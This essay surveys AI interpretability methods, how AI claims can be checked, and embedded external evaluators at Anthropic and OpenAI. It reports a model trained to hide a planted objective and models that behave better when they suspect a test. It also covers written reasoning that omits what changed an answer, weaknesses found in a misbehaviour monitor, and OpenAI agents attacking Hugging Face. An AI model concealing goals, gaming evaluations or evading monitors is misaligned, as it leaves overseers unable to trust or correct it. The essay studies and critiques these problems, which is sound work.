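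Interventions can mislead in two further ways. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that altering a network's internal activity can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The behaviour then changes as predicted even though the explanation is wrong. Researchers also have some freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried the change at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect, which makes a success less surprising.

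An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury in which others do the work of members who stay at home. Many parts of a model can likewise stand in for each other, so suppressing one may change nothing even if the model normally relies on it.

### Finding a planted flaw blind

Researchers who know what they are looking for may find it whether or not their method works. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by hiding a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it.

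The team chose a flaw involving reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They wrote documents about an invented study that found 52 odd preferences in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents and then rewarded it for satisfying most of the preferences. The model also began to satisfy others that it had only read about. For example, it often ended a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The team also penalised the model for mentioning the preferences, so asking about them directly didn't reveal them.

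Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so their success supports the value of access to the weights and data more than the value of any one kind of explanation.

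Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same kind of model, but they already knew the secret. They found features for the invented preferences, which included telling users to call 911 and urging them to vote, and suppressed them. In one conversation about law schools, this reduced the share of the model's continuations that told the user to call 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote from 56% to 0%. This confirms that the features affected the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that someone who didn't know the secret would have found them.

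AI agents can repeat the blind version of the test many times. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Agents that could read these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately flawed model than agents that couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without the flawed model's training data. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true ones, so the researchers also checked their findings with other methods.

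When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know the right answer in advance, unlike in a real audit. But accidental flaws may look quite different from planted ones. Auditors who know that every model in a test has a flaw will also keep searching until they find one, so a fair test should include some models with nothing planted.

### Comparing with a control

An explanation of what a network has learned should not work equally well for a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this principle to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Some kinds of map hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. People had found these maps convincing, although they showed very little about the network.

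Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2025. They extracted features from models with random weights and had an automated system label and score those features. The scores were close to those for trained models. This can happen because even a random network responds differently to different words, and a feature for a single word is easy to label. A high readability score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

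Other researchers use small classifiers called probes to test whether a model's activity contains some piece of information. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from this activity, and then to predict labels they had assigned to words at random.

| Probe | Correct on parts of speech | Correct on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (linear) | about 97% | about 71% |
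| More flexible | about 97% | about 93% |

The language model could not have learned the random labels, so the probes must have memorised them. Both probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the flexible one was so good at memorising that its success showed little about the model.

Lindsey and colleagues also used a control when studying the planted flaw. One feature for the invented study was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they presented the same questions and statements without the conversation format, the feature was active for only one of them, a request for a poem. Because only the format differed, this is good evidence that training had tied the feature to the model's role as an assistant.

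A useful explanation should also do better than simpler tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to detect harmful text, but the neurons may still be better for someone who wants to know how a model handles such text or who has no labelled examples.

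### Several accounts of one network

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small network had learned addition on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 is 3. The network represented each number as an angle and added the angles. Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some other networks used a different method, which they called the "pizza". On a clock face, the points halfway between 1 and 2, between 12 and 3, and between 11 and 4 all lie on one line through the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 3, so a network can find the answer from the line. Both kinds of network arrange numbers in a circle, so someone who checked only for the circle could easily choose the wrong explanation.

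A more troubling problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks of only a handful of neurons on simple logical tasks, so that they could search each network exhaustively. They found many different parts of a network that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and more than one way to interpret each part. Even in networks this small, passing a test didn't single out one explanation.

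The choice of tool matters in large models too. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and drew its graph with two kinds of imitation. One graph showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The other merged them into a single early step. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show a stage in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If those features also strengthen each other in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

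Researchers also disagree about what the parts of a network are. Most of the work above assumes that networks pack many concepts into each neuron, which researchers must separate before they can interpret the network. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this assumption came from misreading early evidence. The most famous evidence was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had also found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network studied in the field's early years. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, researchers may not need an imitation. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

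Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one true way to divide a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the only correct level. Different accounts of how language models add numbers may likewise be compatible. Some researchers describe a collection of rules of thumb, and others describe a version of the clock method. Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway that roughly estimates a sum's size and another that works out its last digit. This combination has something in common with both descriptions.

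But if two accounts predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong about its effect, and researchers can carry out the intervention to find out which.

### What a readable account leaves out

To make a graph readable, researchers remove the parts that contribute least. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the influence in the graph the remaining parts account for.

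| Parts kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can take in 27 parts fairly quickly, but they leave out about two-fifths of the influence. This matters little if the missing share is routine grammar, as it may be for a question about capitals, but in a safety check it could be what the reader needs to know.

Sometimes the method leaves out the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from. Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph showed that (B) led to the answer "B", but not how the model had picked out 1945, because it did that through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for harmful software that had been disguised with odd capital letters and spelling. Almost every part of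 the graph for the disguised words was an unexplained correction, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues rightly conclude that failing to find a dangerous mechanism should make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe, because their method could easily miss one.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to obtain, but it is a weak one because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. When Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer, its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. Without a suggestion, its written steps described using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph of its internal computation showed no sign of a calculation.

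In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

Newer models may make the problem worse, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

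Written reasoning is still worth reading, because a model has to use what it has written when a problem is too long to solve in one pass. Readers can also test the reasoning by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes, or by changing something the text never mentions and seeing whether the answer stays the same. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs like the one for Dallas to look for mismatches between individual written steps and the model's internal calculation.

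### Whether good behaviour is enough

Given these difficulties, some people, whom Queloz and Beckmann call "indifferentists", think it's better to test what a system does and not worry about how it does it. The view has a lot in its favour. Tests of behaviour measure what users care about, and a computer can run millions of them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that many of the problems that lead people to demand explanations, such as bias, have other solutions. An explanation that works for a quarter of prompts seems a poor substitute for a long record of correct answers.

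Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor who asks an AI system about a puzzling patient. The system may have scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but the doctor needs to know whether it is right about this patient. Its record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, which the doctor doesn't yet know. They conclude that the doctor needs to know something about the process that produced the answer.

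The doctor could judge a human colleague by asking some questions, because someone who explains a disease well can usually also predict its course and choose a treatment. Queloz and Beckmann argue that inferring one ability from another is much less safe with language models, because a different mechanism may produce each answer. Nguyen notes that AI systems have solved research-level problems in mathematics but have also asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

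Two models can also behave alike in tests for different reasons. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and then confirm that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined such models and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model that has lost the knowledge could get the same score as one in which it is only hidden, but someone might be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

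The reply shows that tests of behaviour leave a gap, but it doesn't show that current explanations can fill it. A doctor can't yet get a reliable account of why a system suggested a particular diagnosis. A good record is enough for routine uses that resemble the tests, if mistakes would do little harm. Explanations are most valuable where the record is least informative, as with rare cases or models that may behave differently when tested.

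In some safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model was treating the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. They could not have learned this from the test scores alone. But removing part of a model's activity can also cause behaviour that the model would never otherwise show, so the result is much more convincing if removing unrelated representations of the same strength has no such effect.

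## Whether AI research has what made other fields trustworthy

Most people who read that researchers replaced the concept of Texas with California inside Claude could not repeat the experiment, so they have to take the researchers' word for it, as they do with physicists and the Higgs boson. Particle physicists have earned that trust because specialists in neighbouring areas can judge their work, rival teams check each other's results, people who were free to disagree ended up agreeing, and many of the field's predictions came true. AI researchers can repeat experiments far more cheaply than physicists and can see every part of the object they study, but they are well behind in reaching agreement and making predictions that come true.

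### Who can judge whose work

People who train, test and interpret language models mostly use similar programs and network designs, so they can follow much of each other's work. But the field also draws on statistics, neuroscience, philosophy and other subjects, and Nguyen notes that each has its own standards. Researchers use even basic words differently. Williams and colleagues point out that some use "feature" for a part of a network and others for whatever that part responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so two people who disagree about how many features a model has may be counting different things.

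In AI research, it is also harder to know which specialist to ask when something goes wrong. If the CMS detector gave the wrong mass for the Z boson, physicists could question the people responsible for the crystals, the electronics and the software in turn. Nguyen observes that researchers often can't tell whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Each specialist might then check one part carefully and find nothing wrong.

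Overlapping competence still helps when companies let outsiders examine their systems. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. In both cases, outsiders learned enough in three weeks to find faults in a system they had not built, but they needed the company's invitation. CMS physicists can read in detail how ATLAS calibrates its detector, whereas AI companies keep much of their training methods secret from each other.

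### Copying the experiment

An AI researcher can give a sceptic the code, the data and the network itself, whereas a physicist can't hand over a copy of the Large Hadron Collider. Nguyen counts this as a real advantage over other sciences. AI systems can now also do much of the work of repeating results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had essentially solved the benchmark.

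A rule requiring every paper to include its data would have caused serious trouble for Schön, who had deleted most of his. But rerunning the same code also repeats any mistake in it, just as OPERA's second neutrino run repeated the error in its clock. Nguyen therefore distinguishes getting the same numbers again from reaching the same conclusion under different conditions, and finds problems with both. Two programs meant to use the same learning method can perform quite differently, and researchers have often had to revise their view of which method is best after changing the experimental settings.

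Full access to a model mostly benefits its owner. Anyone with enough computing power can examine a model whose weights are public, but the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Outsiders checking claims about those models depend on what the company lets them see.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September, as public concern grew, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto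 their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. After examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

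Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risks, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms which evidence was missing. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and redactions made little difference to the report's conclusions except where noted.

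OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

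| Assessor | What readers may not see | What the assessor may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information Anthropic chose to redact | Whether important findings depended on redacted information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
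| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see findings that the public can't.

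Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

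CMS did not need permission from ATLAS to publish its own value for the mass of the Higgs boson, whereas OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access. This form of independence is much weaker, but it still has some value. Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for these assessments, and METR has publicly disagreed with a company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By Goldman's test, METR's agreement about the low risk is stronger evidence because METR was willing to disagree about the threshold.

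### What the experts agree about

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is the broadest statement of expert opinion. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They treat it as established that people still understand little about how general-purpose AI models work internally, that new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will perform in use. They report wide disagreement about what to expect from these systems, including how likely people are to lose control of them.

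A panel can hide its disagreements, as the geneticists did in 1956, so this report is more credible for describing them. But what the AI experts agree on is mostly what they don't understand. Particle physicists agree that they can't explain dark matter, but they also agree on the Standard Model. A company that says it understands its AI model is therefore contradicting the consensus, unless it means something much narrower.

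Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree even about what a successful explanation would look like. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not yet settled its basic concepts and methods. Some researchers hope to explain networks fully by finding their true parts. They are troubled by feature splitting, in which a tool finds one feature or several narrower ones depending on the experimenter's settings. If a network has one true set of parts, at most one of these results can be right.

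Others expect different divisions to suit different purposes, so splitting doesn't worry them much. Someone who wants to detect deception may need different parts from someone who wants to know how a model adds. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that moved towards partial, practical tools are closer to this view. Cammarata's claim that ordinary neurons can be made readable gives some hope to people who hold the other view.

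By Solomon's standard this is healthy, since neither approach has had all the successes. But interpretability researchers don't meet Miller's first condition for treating a consensus as evidence, which is that the experts share basic assumptions about what they are studying. They could come closer without settling what a feature is, if they regularly agreed in advance on what a given change to a model would do.

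### What the field can predict

The field's best predictions are about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power:

loss above its minimum = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers this part of the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%. A developer can fit the curve to cheap models and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

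This is novel prediction. Nguyen reports that such scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, although researchers keep revising their exact form. In his other example, theorists worked out how a network would behave if its layers were infinitely wide, and used the result to predict how developers should adjust some training settings, such as the size of each change to the weights, as models grow.

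But people outside AI companies want to know whether a model will give dangerous medical advice or break into a computer, and they can't learn that from its loss. Scaling laws are closer to the Babylonians' eclipse cycle than to Newton's theory, because researchers found the pattern in their results and still have only partial explanations of it. Nguyen counts them among the few exceptions in a field whose predictions mostly hold only in closely related settings, whereas the theory of gravity covers both a falling stone and the Moon. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which inputs will differ too much from the training data for a network to handle. Weather forecasters have the same problem with storms stronger than any on record.

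Nguyen also observes that most progress in AI comes from trying things and seeing what works, and seldom from testing a prediction made beforehand. This is partly habit. Physicists spent years measuring a single number, the muon's magnetism, but experiments on a finished model are quick, so a team could write down its predictions for a thousand interventions, run them all and publish how accurate the predictions were.

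### Models that are soon replaced

Physicists could check their 2022 measurement of the electron against the one from 2008 because both measured the same kind of thing, but AI companies replace their models every few months. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has assessed, including OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's July models came out in November, nearly four months later and only days before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2.

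An explanation of one model may also hold for the next, but researchers have to check. If a company keeps the weights of an old model, anyone with access can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, an advantage that historians and astronomers lack. By then, however, the result may be of little use for understanding the models people are using.

Assessors can also test a model too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a model for a long time before its release, and the danger depends partly on how well they monitor it. This is Apollo's main argument for working inside companies, and it is a good one, although Apollo has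 a stake in the conclusion.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an electron, an AI model might behave better because someone is measuring it. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects their behaviour.

The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, the testers will see it misbehave in only a tenth of that 5%:

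0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

Testers would find five failures in 1,000 tests, whereas 1,000 ordinary uses would produce 50. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, so finding no suspicion there is weak evidence that there was none. One question in Apollo's pilot is whether reasoning related to subversion would be detectable at all.

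Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients who know they are being treated may report feeling better, so doctors don't tell them which treatment they are getting. It is harder to keep a model from noticing a test when its training data includes a lot about how people test models. One alternative is to look at what models do in ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their controls during use inside the company, where the models have less reason to think the situation is artificial.

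### When AI does the explaining

Physicists use computers to analyse their data, but people decide what the results mean. In AI research, models increasingly interpret results too. They label the parts of other models, describe those models' internal activity in English and search them for hidden flaws.

AI systems are already very good at rerunning published research, which has a known result to match. That doesn't show they can choose the best of several explanations of a model, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance.

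Researchers could ask an AI system to choose between the explanations in each of many pairs and compare its choices with those of human experts, but they would need a lot of pairs. With 100 pairs, a score of 60% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the system might be doing little better than chance. The experts could also be wrong, and an explanation they disliked could turn out to be true.

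A model that labels another model's features and a model that checks those labels may have learned from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Neighbouring specialists in a chain can have the same problem if they had the same teacher. Human checks on a random sample of the labels would show how often both models make the same mistake.

An AI system can produce a correct explanation that nobody understands. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, distinguish whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people have grasped it. They say a community understands something collectively if its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing so as people leave. A database of explanations that models wrote and other models approved would not meet this definition,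 because nobody could answer a new question about the explanations without asking the models again.

### What a layperson can ask

Someone outside the field can't judge a graph of features or a scaling law, but can reasonably put some questions to a company or researcher who says that a model is understood:

- Which model do you mean, and which of its behaviours can you explain?
- What did you predict from the explanation before you looked?
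- Who checked this without depending on you, and what could they not see or publish?
- Have you compared the model's behaviour in tests with what it does in ordinary use?
- Can a person explain this and answer new questions about it, or only another AI system?

Some of the answers are public for the claim that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The claim covers only the models the company had on 15 July and one kind of danger, that they would speed up AI research too much. METR checked the claim, agreed with it, and recorded its doubt about the warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR states that it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This gives a layperson fairly good grounds for accepting the claim about July. The claim doesn't cover a model released in November, and it doesn't imply that anyone can explain how the July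 models work, which neither Anthropic nor METR needed to show.

The first two questions have unusually good answers for the Dallas example, and other groups could try the method on open models without Anthropic's permission. But the researchers could explain much less of the model's other behaviour this way.
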